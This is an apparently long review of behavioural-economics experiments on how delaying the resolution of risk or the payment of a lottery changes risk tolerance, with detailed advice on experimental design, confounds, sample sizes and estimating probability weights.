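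Each person chose between safer and riskier lotteries on seven sheets with different combinations of prizes and resolution dates. Von Gaudecker and colleagues then estimated how much each person disliked risk and losses, how much they cared about when they learned the outcome, and how often they chose at random. The timing mattered less than the other three, though some people cared about it a good deal.

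Two of the respondents described in detail were more cautious when the news came late. One of them made more safe choices on a sheet where the riskier option resolved late than on two sheets with early resolution, although nobody could lose money on any of the three. These two cases are weak evidence about the average, and so is the existence of a substantial share who prefer late news, because most people could still prefer early news or not care.

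### Which dates Huang moved

Huang seems to provide more direct support for the prediction. The experiment assigned 150 people, recruited online, to lotteries played out either today or tomorrow. Across one set of questions, people could win $3 or lose $2, with the chance of winning falling from 90% to 10%. The today group required an average risk premium of $0.87, the minimum expected value at which they would accept the lottery. The premium was about $0.30 lower in the tomorrow group. At even odds, the tomorrow group was 26 percentage points more likely to play, after adjusting for age, sex and student status.

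Losses accounted for most of this. When people chose between a sure loss and a 50% chance of losing $3, those deciding for today were roughly risk neutral, while those deciding for tomorrow took the gamble even when its expected loss was about $0.30 larger than the sure loss. When people could only win, delay made them $0.07 more cautious, with a 95% confidence interval from about $0.13 less cautious to $0.27 more cautious. An effect on gains as large as the one on losses is therefore unlikely.

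In Huang's coin-flip example, both lotteries pay on the same day, but in the experiment they probably did not. Huang refers to "sooner and later payments" and never mentions a common payment date, which suggests that people who played the next day were also due their money a day later. If so, the experiment belongs with those that delayed both the resolution and the payment, and it does not contradict *Temporal Risk*.

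The survival-risk model, when extended to losses, predicts that delay makes people more careful about gambles that may lose money, but Huang found that they became less careful. Huang suggests that people avoid such gambles when they resolve today because hearing a result forces them to think about it, which is unpleasant when the result may be a loss. This explanation fits the data on losses, but it also predicts more caution about later gains, and the experiment did not find a significant effect there. The stakes were also unusual because any loss came out of a $4 participation payment, so everyone left with at least $1.

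### Two days of waiting with one's own money

Participants in *Investment, Resolution of Risk, and the Role of Affect* faced a more realistic risk of loss because they had to bring €20 of their own in cash. They divided it between a safe project, which returned 1.2 times the amount invested, and a risky one. The risky project had either a 20% chance of returning nine times the investment or an 80% chance of returning 2.25 times, depending on the participant. Both versions returned 1.8 times the investment on average.

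Participants rolled dice to determine the outcome of the risky project either straight after investing or at a second session two days later. Nobody received any money before the second session. The experimenters asked participants which feelings, such as worry, hope and excitement, they had taken into account when they invested. They later asked those who had waited what the two days had been like.

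The resolution date affected how much people invested, but the effect depended on the chance of success, and people's emotions helped to explain it. Any general claim that late news raises or lowers risk tolerance is therefore suspect. Averaging the two versions of the project could hide an effect that exists in only one of them. The invented weights above also imply an effect that varies with the odds, but there the effect comes from how people treat probabilities. The two accounts may be compatible, since anxiety changes the probability weights in Wu's *Anxiety and Decision Making with Delayed Resolution of Uncertainty*.

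Learning the result early could have had a practical use, because a participant who had just won €180 might start spending it. The experimenters therefore asked those who learned early whether knowing had changed their spending during the two days.

### What people pay to know sooner

Meissner and Pfeiffer dealt with the planning problem by using time instead of money as the reward. Their 61 participants attended an introductory laboratory session, then two 90-minute sessions one week and five weeks later. They spent part of each long session watching YouTube and the rest dragging sliders to set positions on a screen, a task they confirmed was boring. Knowing in advance how much YouTube one will watch in a session five weeks away is of little use, though perhaps of some.

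A coin toss determined whether a participant would watch YouTube for 85 minutes of the last session or for only five. Participants chose whether the toss took place at the end of the introductory session or at the start of the last one. To measure how much they valued the early toss, the experimenters varied how much YouTube time the late-toss option offered in the middle session. Someone who chose the early toss even when the late one came with ten extra minutes gave up those ten minutes to know sooner.

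On average, participants gave up 4.52% of their total YouTube time, or about four of an expected 95 minutes, to learn the outcome five weeks earlier. But most were indifferent, and the average reflects a minority with a strong preference for early news. Nobody had a strong preference for late news.

The 4.52% premium is much smaller than the 31% calculated for the long-run risks model, but the 31% is for news about a lifetime of consumption. The formula that Meissner and Pfeiffer give for a single coin toss produces a premium of 4.2% with the same relative risk aversion of 10 and elasticity of 1.5, if we ignore discounting over five weeks and treat YouTube time as the only consumption that matters. The small premium in the laboratory therefore does not show that the preferences behind the 31% are wrong.

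In the same experiment, Meissner and Pfeiffer also measured each participant's attitudes to risk, delay and uneven consumption, and used them to predict that person's timing premium. The predictions did not correlate significantly with the premiums people revealed. This result is more damaging to recursive utility than the previous one, because the theory can match the average premium with suitable parameter values and still fail to explain who wants early news.

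### Wanting early news is not the same as avoiding risk

Experimenters can ask people when they would like to learn the outcome of a lottery, or measure how much risk people take when that date is fixed. The two results are related, but one does not always predict the other.

Someone may value every dollar equally and find three months of uncertainty as bad as losing $0.50, whichever lottery she holds. At even odds, she would value Noussair and Wu's option A at $9.00 with early news and $8.50 with late news, and option B at $9.88 and $9.38. She would pay up to $0.50 for early news about either lottery, but she would prefer B to A whether the news came early or late, so a sheet of choices between A and B would show no change in her risk tolerance.

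If she can take a sure $9.60 instead, she chooses B when the news comes early and the sure sum when it comes late. Her dislike of waiting for news makes B less attractive but doesn't affect the sure sum, which involves no uncertainty. So researchers may find that late news makes people cautious when they compare a lottery with a sure sum, but find no such effect when they compare two lotteries.

Someone who prefers a lottery that resolves early to the same lottery resolved late should also be more willing to choose the early version over a sure sum. People may not be this consistent, particularly if one group sees only early lotteries and another sees only late ones. Asking people when they want to learn the outcome draws their attention to the date, which they might otherwise ignore.

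The preference for early news also depends on whether the outcome has already been determined. *Preferences over timing of uncertainty under risk and ambiguity* (Zarate-Pina, 2021) reports that Nielsen (2020) found people preferred to learn the result early if the draw had already taken place, but preferred later resolution if it was still to come. Many experiments on "late resolution" postpone the draw itself, whereas a patient with an inherited mutation or a company with a hidden flaw in its product is waiting to discover something that is already true.

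People do not always want early news about a risk. Zarate-Pina cites a study by Lerman and coauthors that offered free genetic testing to people with a family history of breast and ovarian cancer. Only 43% asked for their results, although the information could have helped them decide about preventive surgery. Falk and Zimmermann found that people who faced a loss preferred to postpone the news if they had something to distract them. People who want early news about prizes may therefore not want early news about harm.

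In Zarate-Pina's online experiment, students more often had a strict preference about whether news came all at once or in two stages than about whether it came early or late. When they knew the odds, most wanted it all at once. *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* found that this preference depends on what is uncertain. Most people chose to learn an unknown value gradually but an unknown probability all at once. An experiment that delivers early news all at once and late news in stages would therefore mix preferences about timing and staging, and the preference about staging may be stronger.

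### Which contradictions remain

Several of the apparent contradictions disappear once the dates are written down.

| Experiment | News comes | Payment or consumption comes | What people chose | Effect of the later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2011 | Later | Later | How much risk to take | More risk tolerance |
| Kemel and Paraschiv | Controlled for | Later | How much risk to take | More risk tolerance |
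| *Temporal Risk*, 2022 | Later | On a fixed date | Between early and late lotteries | More pessimism, less sensitivity |
| Huang | Later | Probably later | How much risk to take | More risk tolerance, mainly for losses |
| *Investment, Resolution of Risk, and the Role of Affect* | Later | On a fixed date | How much to invest | Depends on the chance of success |
| Meissner and Pfeiffer | Later | On a fixed date | When to learn the outcome | Most indifferent, some prefer early news |

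Participants were optimistic in the 2011 experiment and pessimistic in the 2022 one. Both results are possible if being paid later makes people optimistic, learning the outcome later makes them pessimistic, and the first effect is stronger. Kemel and Paraschiv's result supports this explanation. However, the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. The same three people wrote both the 2011 and 2022 papers, joined by Kemel for the second. The papers' similar methods make their results easier to compare, but an independent replication would be more useful than another experiment from the same group.

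*Temporal Risk* and Epper and Fehr-Duda's model disagree about the same kind of lottery, one with a fixed payment date, but they agree that learning the outcome late should be relatively more attractive when the chance of winning is small. Other evidence supports this. Zarate-Pina reports that Masatlioglu and coauthors found more people wanting to learn the outcome early as the chance of winning rose, and that in an experiment by Kocher and coauthors a large minority preferred tickets for a later draw of a state lottery, where the chance of a big prize is tiny. The model may therefore be right about gains that are unlikely but wrong about those that are likely.

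This leaves open what happens at even odds. Nielsen's participants, who had a 50% chance of winning, preferred a later draw, but none of Meissner and Pfeiffer's participants, who also faced even odds, strongly preferred a later toss. One difference is that people may enjoy looking forward to a prize, whereas many would hardly enjoy looking forward to 85 minutes of YouTube when the alternative is 85 minutes of sliders. If that is the reason, the effect of late news depends on how people feel about the outcome, and its direction will vary between risks.

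For fairly likely gains, the best available evidence is *Temporal Risk*, which suggests that delaying only the resolution of a risk makes people somewhat more cautious. For losses, the direction of the effect is unknown. The one experiment here with a clear effect on losses probably changed the payment date as well, and it lasted a day.

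## How to design an experiment that isolates the effect of delay

Much of the difference between these experiments' results comes from changing two dates at once. A researcher can avoid this by offering people the same lotteries under three conditions.

### Three conditions

| Condition | Draw | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Everything now | Today | Today |
| Early news | Today | In three months |
| Late news | In three months | In three months |

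The "everything now" and "early news" conditions differ only in the payment date, so comparing them isolates the effect of later consequences. To isolate the effect of later resolution, the experimenter can compare "early news" with "late news", because only the date when people learn the outcome changes. Comparing "everything now" with "late news" mixes the two effects. If the later payment raises the average value people place on a lottery by €8 and the later draw lowers it by €4, an experiment without the "early news" condition will show a rise of €4 but neither of the separate effects.

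Kemel and Paraschiv studied delayed consequences and *Temporal Risk* studied delayed resolution of the risk, but in separate experiments with different people. Running all three conditions in one experiment makes the two effects directly comparable.

A fourth combination, in which the lottery pays today but resolves in three months, cannot exist. If the draw takes place in three months, the experimenter doesn't know how much to pay today. If she makes the draw secretly and pays today, the payment reveals the outcome. A sealed envelope would hide the amount, but the participant couldn't spend the money until it was opened, so the consequence would come later too. Unlike a cash prize, a harm outside the laboratory can begin before anyone recognises it, as it did with DES.

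The prizes and odds have to be the same in every condition. *Heterogeneity in Risky Choice Behaviour in a Broad Population* (von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström, 2009) varied the resolution date across seven sheets of choices, but each sheet also had its own prizes. People were least cautious on one sheet and most cautious on another, even though only the riskier option resolved late on both. The first sheet paid at least €6, while the second could lead to a loss of €9. The effect of the date can therefore only be estimated with a statistical model of how people value the prizes.

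When people choose between a lottery and a sure sum, both should pay out on the same date. The experimenters should also select on the first day which of a person's choices will count for payment. In Noussair and Wu's experiment, students rolled a die to select that choice only on the later date, so until then they could not know which lottery they held. Even if a student had been offered a sure sum and chosen it, she would have had to wait to learn whether she would receive it.

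An experimenter can delay the news of an outcome by rolling a die in three months, or by rolling it today and keeping the result sealed until then. The two designs may produce different findings, because Nielsen's participants wanted early news when the draw had already taken place but not when it was still to come. The sealed result better represents a hidden flaw in a product, because the flaw already exists before anyone discovers it.

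### Choosing a measure

In a certainty-equivalent list, people choose between a lottery and each of a series of sure sums. Someone who prefers the lottery to €34 but prefers €36 to the lottery has a certainty equivalent of about €35. In a two-lottery list, like Noussair and Wu's, people choose between a safer and a riskier lottery as the chance of the higher prize rises. To find matching probabilities, the experimenter offers the same prizes on different dates and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent.

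| Measure | In its favour | Against it | How careless answers distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | Easy to explain, works in all three conditions | Sure sums may have a special appeal | People look less sensitive to probability |
| Two-lottery list | Both options are risky in almost every row | Harder to understand | People look more sensitive to probability |
| Matching probability | Needs no estimate of utility to compare early with late news | Draws attention to the date, and includes impatience if the payment dates differ | People look more sensitive to the probability that varies |

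The distortions arise because some people switch at a random point in the list. With sure sums from €0 to €100, they switch at about €50 on average, whatever the odds. They therefore seem to overvalue a 10% chance of €100 and undervalue a 90% chance, which is the usual sign of insensitivity to probability.

When a list offers choices between two lotteries, people who answer carelessly switch to the riskier one, on average, when the chance of the higher prize reaches 50%. Abdellaoui, Kemel and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences in an Integrated Framework*, explain why this produces the opposite of insensitivity to probability. One of their lists compared €500 or €10 with €150 or €50. The riskier lottery has the higher expected value once the chance of the higher prize passes about 10%, so a person who switches at 50% looks extremely cautious. Another list compared €500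 or nothing with €400 or €350. A risk-neutral person would switch at about 78% on this list, so the same careless person looks reckless. Their 100 students in Berlin were nevertheless insensitive to probability, so careless answers cannot explain that result.

People may think less carefully about money that is months away. If they do, their certainty equivalents will make them look less sensitive to the odds when delay has only made their answers noisier. A sensible design uses certainty equivalents for most questions and adds a few lists of choices between two lotteries. If a change in sensitivity appears in both, carelessness is unlikely to be the cause.

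Matching probabilities work well for comparing early and late news when the payment date is fixed, but they measure risk tolerance poorly when the payment date changes, because the answers then also reflect impatience. *Avoiding the Curves* (Laury, McInnes and colleagues, 2012) used almost the same questions to measure impatience. Participants chose between a 50% chance of $200 in three weeks and a slightly higher chance of $200 in twelve weeks. Someone who first chose to wait when the later chance reached 52.7% had a yearly discount rate between 28% and 35%.

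### Confounds and their remedies

| Problem | Comparisons it can distort | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Any in which the two options pay on different dates | Pay the lottery and the sure sum on the same date |
| Distrust of future payment | Everything now with either delayed condition, and possibly early with late news | Have a known institution guarantee payment in writing, and ask people how likely they think payment is |
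| Unequal effort to collect the money | All | Send every payment by bank transfer |
| Special pull of the present | Everything now with either delayed condition | Repeat the design with every date a few weeks later |
| A change in circumstances | Everything now with either delayed condition | Choose a period in which income and expenses are stable |
| Information useful for planning | Early with late news | Use modest prizes or rewards that people cannot save |
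| Order effects | All, if the same people face several conditions | Randomise the order |
| Coarse choice lists | All | Use smaller steps, or a second list with finer steps |

Preventing discounting from affecting the answers is better than correcting for it afterwards, because the correction depends heavily on assumptions. Laury and colleagues estimated an average discount rate of 12.2% a year with their own method and 14.1% with another method that allowed for risk aversion. When they assumed that people value every dollar equally, the estimate rose to 55.5%. Abdellaoui and colleagues obtained 5.9% when they assumed expected utility and 14.1% when they allowed for probability weighting, using the same data.

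The effort of collecting a prize can distort the comparison between early and late news. Suppose a participant has to return to the laboratory in three months to collect her prize, and she would pay $1 to avoid the trip. If she learns today that she has won only $0.50, she can stay at home, but if the draw takes place in three months, she has to make the trip to find out what she won. Late news then makes the riskier option slightly less attractive, for a reason unrelated to her attitude to uncertainty.

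In Berlin, Abdellaoui and colleagues paid all winnings by bank transfer, so delayed winnings took no more effort to collect than immediate ones. Each winner received a signed certificate with the amount, the transfer date and the contact details of the person responsible. The research centre that guaranteed the payments also helped to run the laboratory, so the students knew the centre.

The bank transfers took three days, even for payments due "today". This made the conditions more alike, but no payment was immediate. Laury and colleagues used a front-end delay, in which even the earliest payment came after three weeks. In a second experiment, they found that discount rates depended on the length of this delay, which suggests that the delay removes some of the extra weight people give to the present. A front-end delay is therefore a problem if the researcher wants to know how people treat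 immediate outcomes.

The researcher can run the design twice, once starting today and once with every date three weeks later. In the second version, the everything-now condition becomes a lottery that resolves and pays in three weeks. If the later payment increases risk tolerance only in the version that starts today, the likely reason is that people give special weight to the present. If it increases risk tolerance in both versions, people seem to be reacting to delay more generally.

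In the survival-risk model, doubt about payment is the suspected cause of the effect, so a researcher has to vary it rather than eliminate it to find out whether it matters. She can give a random half of the participants in the delayed conditions a stronger guarantee and check whether they believe it. She can also add a condition in which everything happens today but there is a stated 10% chance that the experimenters cancel the payment. If this changes choices in the same way as a delay, doubt about payment becomes a more plausible explanation.

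The size of the prizes is a compromise. Abdellaoui and colleagues offered up to €500 because it is hard to learn from small sums how the value of money falls as people get more of it. But large prizes also make early news more useful for planning, so smaller ones are safer for comparing early with late news. The researcher can also ask people afterwards whether the news changed their spending, as in *Investment, Resolution of Risk, and the Role of Affect*.

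A coarse list can still be useful if the researcher only wants an average. On a list with steps of ten percentage points, a shift of two points moves roughly one person in five to a different row, so the average still changes by about two points. But the other four seem not to have changed, and the rounding adds noise. Von Gaudecker and colleagues first showed people four rows that were 25 points apart and then, if their answers were consistent, a second list with steps of ten points around their switching point. Some participants could have gained by switching later on the first list, because the second would then have offered the same prizes with a higher chance of the better one. Von Gaudecker and colleagues doubt that this was a major problem, because they had not announced the second list and saw no sign that people learned to switch later.

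### How many people to recruit

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect, which researchers usually express as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. Power is the chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the effect is real. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, each of two groups needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², or 15.7 / d²

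people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. An effect of 0.2 requires about 393 people in each group, and an effect of 0.08 about 2,450. A researcher with three separate groups would therefore need about 1,180 or 7,350 people in total. If she tests both later payment and later resolution and lowers the significance level to 2.5% for each test, an effect of 0.2 requires about 475 people per group.

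The effect could realistically be small. Calderon and colleagues estimated the effect of distance in time at 0.08, but they measured abstract thinking, which is supposed to be one cause of risk tolerance, rather than risk tolerance itself. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 published studies of the theory with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was a correlation below 0.10, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2.

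Noussair and Wu published every student's choices, which allow a more direct estimate. The average fall of 0.23 safe choices in their main treatment is about 0.16 standard deviations. An experiment with two separate groups would need about 620 people in each to detect an effect of that size.

Testing the same people in both conditions requires far fewer participants because it removes the lasting differences between them. If r is the correlation between a person's answers in the two conditions, the study needs about 15.7 × (1 − r) / d² people in total.

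| Effect size | Two separate groups, total | Same people, r = 0.5 | Same people, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 786 | about 200 | about 80 |
| 0.08 | about 4,900 | about 1,230 | about 490 |

The correlation between the two sheets in Noussair and Wu's main treatment was 0.55. With that correlation, about 280 people would be enough to detect the effect they found, compared with about 1,240 in separate groups. In Berlin, students' answers to identical questions correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so 0.8 is about the best a researcher can expect from one list per condition. Several lists per condition would reduce the noise.

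People who see several conditions may notice what the experiment is about. They may then change their answers because they think they should, or repeat them to seem consistent. Lampe and Weber (2021), in *Intertemporal Prospect Theory*, criticize the experiment by Andreoni, Feldman and Sprenger for showing participants nearly identical choice lists one after another, which may have encouraged them to give the same answer each time. Repeated answers could also hide an effect in a comparison of nearly identical delayed lotteries.

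To reduce the problem, the researcher can randomize the order of the conditions, separate them with other questions or run them on different days. She can also compare only the first condition each person saw. This loses the benefit of testing each person in several conditions, but if the result differs greatly from that of the full analysis, it would suggest that the order matters.

She should recruit a few more people than the formula requires. Calderon and colleagues lost about 6% of their responses to repeat participation, technical errors and missing answers. Careless answers are a bigger problem outside the university. In von Gaudecker and colleagues' sample of the Dutch population, 35% of the choice lists contained at least one clear error, such as switching back and forth or turning down a larger, guaranteed prize. Excluding all those lists would discard about a third of the data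 and probably make the sample less representative.

Real payments can be affordable even in a large sample if only some participants are paid. The Berlin students, for example, each had a one in ten chance of being paid for one of their choices. Lampe and Weber found no noticeable difference between choices for real and hypothetical money in a representative sample. Real money is still preferable in a study of delay, because people have no reason to doubt a payment they know is hypothetical.

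### From choices to probability weights

Nora is a hypothetical respondent who values four lotteries in each condition. Her choice lists narrow to steps of €2, and the table gives the midpoint between the last guaranteed amount she refused and the first she accepted.

| Lottery | Everything now | Early news | Late news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of €100, otherwise nothing | €9 | €13 | €13 |
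| 50% chance of €100, otherwise nothing | €35 | €43 | €39 |
| 90% chance of €100, otherwise nothing | €73 | €79 | €71 |
| 50% chance of €100, otherwise €50 | €71 | €75 | €73 |

The analysis begins with her utility. Suppose the utility of x euros is x^ρ. If ρ is 1, she values every euro equally, and a lower ρ means that extra euros lose value faster. Let w be the weight she gives to a 50% chance. Her answers to the two 50% lotteries in the everything-now condition then imply that

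35^ρ = w × 100^ρ

71^ρ = w × 100^ρ + (1 − w) × 50^ρ.

A computer can solve these two equations for their two unknowns by trying different values of ρ, which gives a ρ of about 0.79. The same calculation gives 0.78 for both early and late news, so delay has hardly changed her utility. Without the lottery that pays at least €50, there would be only one equation, and nobody could tell whether her caution came from utility or probability weighting.

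With ρ set to 0.78 in all three conditions, each answer to a lottery that pays €100 or nothing gives a probability weight, w(p) = (certainty equivalent / 100)^0.78. A 50% chance in the everything-now condition, for example, has a weight of 0.35^0.78, or 0.44.

The weights can then be summarised by a more general version of Prelec's curve,

w(p) = exp(−η × (−ln p)^γ).

The number γ mainly measures sensitivity, and a value below 1 means that the person is insensitive to probability in the usual way. The number η mainly measures pessimism, with higher values meaning more of it. Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line,

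ln(−ln w) = ln η + γ × ln(−ln p),

so fitting a line through Nora's three points gives both numbers.

| | Everything now | Early news | Late news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a 10% chance | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Weight of a 50% chance | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Weight of a 90% chance | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity (γ) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Pessimism (η) | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The later payment makes Nora more optimistic and barely affects her sensitivity. The later draw makes her less sensitive and somewhat more pessimistic.

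One person's answers are too sensitive to small mistakes to support such conclusions. If a careless tick had made Nora switch one row earlier on the lottery that pays at least €50, her certainty equivalent in the everything-now condition would have been €69 instead of €71. The estimate of ρ would then have been 0.90, and the weight of a 50% chance would have been 0.39 instead of 0.44, a larger change than the later draw produced.

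Researchers therefore estimate all the numbers together from many choices, and allow for mistakes. Abdellaoui and colleagues assume that a person chooses the riskier option with probability

Φ((value of riskier option − value of safer option) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the two options are equally attractive, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as the riskier option becomes much better. The number σ measures how noisy the choices are. A computer then searches for the values of ρ, γ, η and σ that make the observed choices most likely, a method called maximum likelihood.

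A researcher studying delay should estimate these parameters, including σ, separately for each condition. If she holds σ constant across conditions, noisier answers about distant money can look like a change in the probability weights. She should also account for the correlation between choices by the same person.

Leaving out probability weighting would distort the results. Abdellaoui and colleagues estimated a ρ of 0.27 when they assumed that people take probabilities at face value, and 0.51 when they dropped that assumption. Pessimism about probabilities accounted for much of the apparent rapid fall in the value of additional money.

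The lotteries also need to cover a wide range of odds. To measure utility, Abdellaoui and colleagues changed the prizes in some lists while keeping the odds at which a risk-neutral person would switch at 44%. In other lists, they varied those odds from 10% to 78% to measure the probability weights. They suggest that Andersen and coauthors found an unusual weighting curve, with too much sensitivity in the middle, partly because the four lists in that study covered only 30% to 45%.

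This design also avoids an unresolved dispute about whether people weight probabilities separately for each date or weight whole streams of payments, because both methods give the same value to a lottery that pays on a single date. Andreoni and his coauthors favoured separate weighting, but Lampe and Weber later found that weighting whole streams predicted choices better.

### Deciding in advance what would count against each model

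With three conditions, several numbers to estimate and many possible exclusions, a researcher can almost always find a pattern that seems to support her favourite model. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data, makes this harder. The plan should state which results would count against each model.

| Result | Model it counts against |
|---|---|
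| The probability weights differ between everything now and early news | Discounted expected utility, and the basic survival-risk model |
| Late news makes people more pessimistic than early news | The survival-risk model |
| A guarantee that people believe leaves the effect of delay unchanged | The survival-risk model |
| Delay changes the probability weights but not utility | Risk aversion that declines with the horizon |
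| Late news makes people more risk tolerant even though they dislike the wait | Worry while waiting |
| The matching probability for late news stays the same when the prizes change | Kreps and Porteus's model, if timing matters at all |

Answers like Nora's from a group of people would therefore count against the survival-risk model in two ways, but only if the remedies for the confounds had worked. Otherwise, a change in circumstances or useful early news could explain some of the same results.

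The plan should also name the statistical test, because a researcher who chooses it after seeing the data can pick whichever test gives the preferred result. Two defensible tests give very different p-values for the effect in Noussair and Wu's main treatment. A sign test, which counts only how many people moved in each direction, gives 0.007. A t-test of the average change in the same 44 students gives about 0.27, mainly because of the one student who became far more cautious. Without that student, the t-test gives about 0.02.

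Researchers can also use a registered plan to explain why they included each condition. Cappelen, Sorensen and colleagues registered an experiment in which people take risks on behalf of someone else. The two main treatments vary whether the decision maker ever learns what happened to the other person. Two more vary when the uncertainty resolves, to help interpret the choices of people who never learn the outcome.

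Some of the models predict no difference between two conditions. A result that is not statistically significant doesn't confirm this prediction, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The researcher has to decide beforehand the largest difference she would treat as no difference, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. If that limit is 0.2 standard deviations in either direction and the true difference is zero, she needs about 430 people in each of two separate groups for an 80% chance of ruling out larger differences.

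## Testing the effect for catastrophes, professional decision makers and AI systems

Lottery experiments with students leave out most of what makes decisions about catastrophes hard. A catastrophe is a very unlikely loss that falls largely on people who did not choose the risk, and an organisation usually makes the decision. Researchers cannot stage a catastrophe. They can use a workable substitute for each missing feature, but every substitute has its own weakness.

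### Substitutes for a real catastrophe

A researcher can create real losses by paying people first and then letting them lose the money. Suppose participants earn €50 in one session and later face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all of it. The expected loss is five cents, so a participant who values every euro equally and would pay €1 to remove the risk is giving that chance twenty times its proper weight. Losing €50 is still not a catastrophe. People may also not yet think of the money as their own, though having them earn it some weeks earlier should help.

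Delay makes this design harder to run. If the experimenter holds the €50 until the date of the possible loss, participants may see it as a prize they might not get. This matters because, in the survival-risk model, delay makes people less careful about missing a prize but can make them more careful about a loss. If she hands over the money today, she may have to collect it from the participant in two years. Losing a deposit of their own money would feel more like a loss to participants, but few people would leave €50 with a laboratory for two years.

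In one experiment on delayed losses, Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues separately varied when people learned whether they would be punished and when the punishment took effect. Deterrence neither rose nor fell steadily as the delay grew. A study that compares only two dates could miss such a pattern, so a test of delayed losses should include at least three.

If people would pay almost as much to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk as a 1 in 1,000 risk, they may not have noticed the difference, or they may be weighting probabilities in the usual way. On Prelec's curve, if we extend it that far, the weight falls only from 7.2% to 4.8% when the probability falls tenfold. Asking participants which risk is larger, and by how many times, helps separate the two explanations.

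Written scenarios can include deaths and delays of many years, which real-money experiments cannot. But participants lose no money by answering carelessly, and they may give whichever answer sounds responsible. Scenarios may also understate the effect of delay. In Savadori and Mittone's work, a six-month delay changed imagined choices less than real ones, although the difference could be due to chance. A researcher can also give the same people one small lottery for real money and check whether those who respond to delay in the scenario also respond to it in the lottery.

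Professionals who approve drug trials or product releases are the most relevant participants, but there are few of them. If 60 professionals each answer for two dates, and their two answers correlate at 0.5, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is about 0.36 standard deviations. Committees are even harder to study, because each one produces a single decision. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with separate groups would take almost 800 committees, or nearly 4,000 people if each has five members. A small committee study is still useful if the members write down their private answers before the discussion, because the researcher can then see whether discussion makes the group more or less responsive to delay.

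Organisations also reward people for particular results. In *Risking Other People's Money*, by Andersson, Holm and colleagues, decision makers responded strongly to pay schemes that rewarded them for taking risks with other people's money, although altruistic people did so less. An experiment on delay could pay half the decision makers a bonus before the outcome is known and the other half afterwards. The early bonus would imitate the incentives of a manager who expects to have left by the time anything goes wrong, though a few euros are a much weaker incentive than a career.

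### Choosers who never learn what happened

People seem to take about as much risk for others as for themselves. Batteux and coauthors' meta-analysis of 49 studies found only small overall differences. *Risk-taking on behalf of others* (Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga, 2020) found a weak tendency to take less risk with another person's money, although participants believed that other people would take more.

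Caution on someone else's behalf can be unkind. *Antisocial motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience* reports two experiments in which people were more cautious for others than for themselves only when the riskier option had the higher expected value, so their caution cost the other person money on average. Only participants classified as antisocial based on their other choices behaved this way.

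Risk-taking may also depend on what people learn after they choose. Lee (2018), in *The Effect of Feedback Content and Timing on Self-other Gap in Risk-taking*, suspected that differences in feedback explain why earlier studies had conflicting results, and designed an experiment that varied the timing and content of feedback. Some participants saw only the result of the lottery they chose, while others also saw the result of the one they turned down. A company that cancels a product is like the first group, because it never learns whether the product would have been safe.

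The experiment that Cappelen and colleagues registered in 2019 goes further, because some choosers never learn anything about the outcome. Norwegian adults chose between a sure payment and the roll of a die on behalf of a stranger, whom the researchers later recruited through an online labour market. Each chooser compared each of four dice with seven sure amounts. The best rolls paid 240 kroner, about €24. For one in five choosers, the researchers carried out one of the decisions.

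The strangers received their money on one fixed date, about five months after the experiment began. A computer drew the outcomes as soon as the choosers had finished, so only the date when choosers learned the result varied. Choosers had no money at stake, which rules out discounting and doubts about their own payment as explanations. The "never" condition would be impossible if people chose for themselves, because they would learn the result when they were paid.

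| When the chooser learns the outcome | Choosers | Share of choices in favour of the die |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 494 | 44.0% |
| After one week | 498 | 44.9% |
| After three months | 531 | 44.8% |
| Never | 496 | 43.4% |

The researchers had predicted that people would take more risk with a three-month delay than with a one-week delay, but they did not. The first full account of the results, *Risk taking on behalf of others* by Cappelen, Sørensen and colleagues, estimates that learning the outcome after three months instead of immediately raised the share by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to +4. The top of that interval is about 0.15 standard deviations, so the data leave little room for an effect as large as the one Noussair and Wu found when they also delayed the payment.

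That account also estimated that the typical chooser had a slightly greater taste for risk in the three-month and "never" groups, but that other differences cancelled this out. The 2025 version, *Risk taking on behalf of others* (Cappelen, Sørensen and colleagues), finds no difference in how the groups made their decisions, so the earlier estimate deserves little weight.

The chooser's own willingness to take risks mattered much more than when they would learn the outcome. People who rated this willingness one point higher on a seven-point scale chose the die about five percentage points more often. Their beliefs about other people's willingness made almost no difference. In a pilot with 168 students, those who would never learn the outcome relied more on such beliefs, but there was no clear sign of this in the main experiment. An organisation worried about recklessness with other people's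 safety might therefore do better to consider who makes the decision than when that person will learn the result.

This is good evidence about small gains for strangers but much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the worst outcome was a missed bonus, the smallest chance was one in six, and nobody could blame the chooser. Some answers were also careless, since in 11% of the lists people switched from the sure amount to the die as the sure amount grew. A good follow-up would replace the prizes with a rare deduction from the stranger's pay and tell half the choosers that the stranger will learn their names.

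### A check with two questions

A busy expert may not sit through 28 choices, but she can answer two questions about a harm and a benefit that stay the same:

1. What is the highest probability of this harm at which you would still go ahead, if the harm would show tomorrow?
2. What is the highest probability if it would show in two years?

A consistent decision maker's two answers should differ only by the discount she applies to the loss, because the benefit and the size of the loss cancel when one risk limit is divided by the other. At 5% a year, the second answer should be 1.05² ≈ 1.10 times the first. If the harm is deaths and she does not discount deaths, the two answers should be equal.

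Suppose an engineer would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of a harm tomorrow, but a 3 in 10,000 risk of the same harm in two years. A 5% annual discount rate would justify raising her limit to only 1.1 in 10,000. Discounting alone could explain her answers only at a rate of 73% a year, which hardly anyone would defend.

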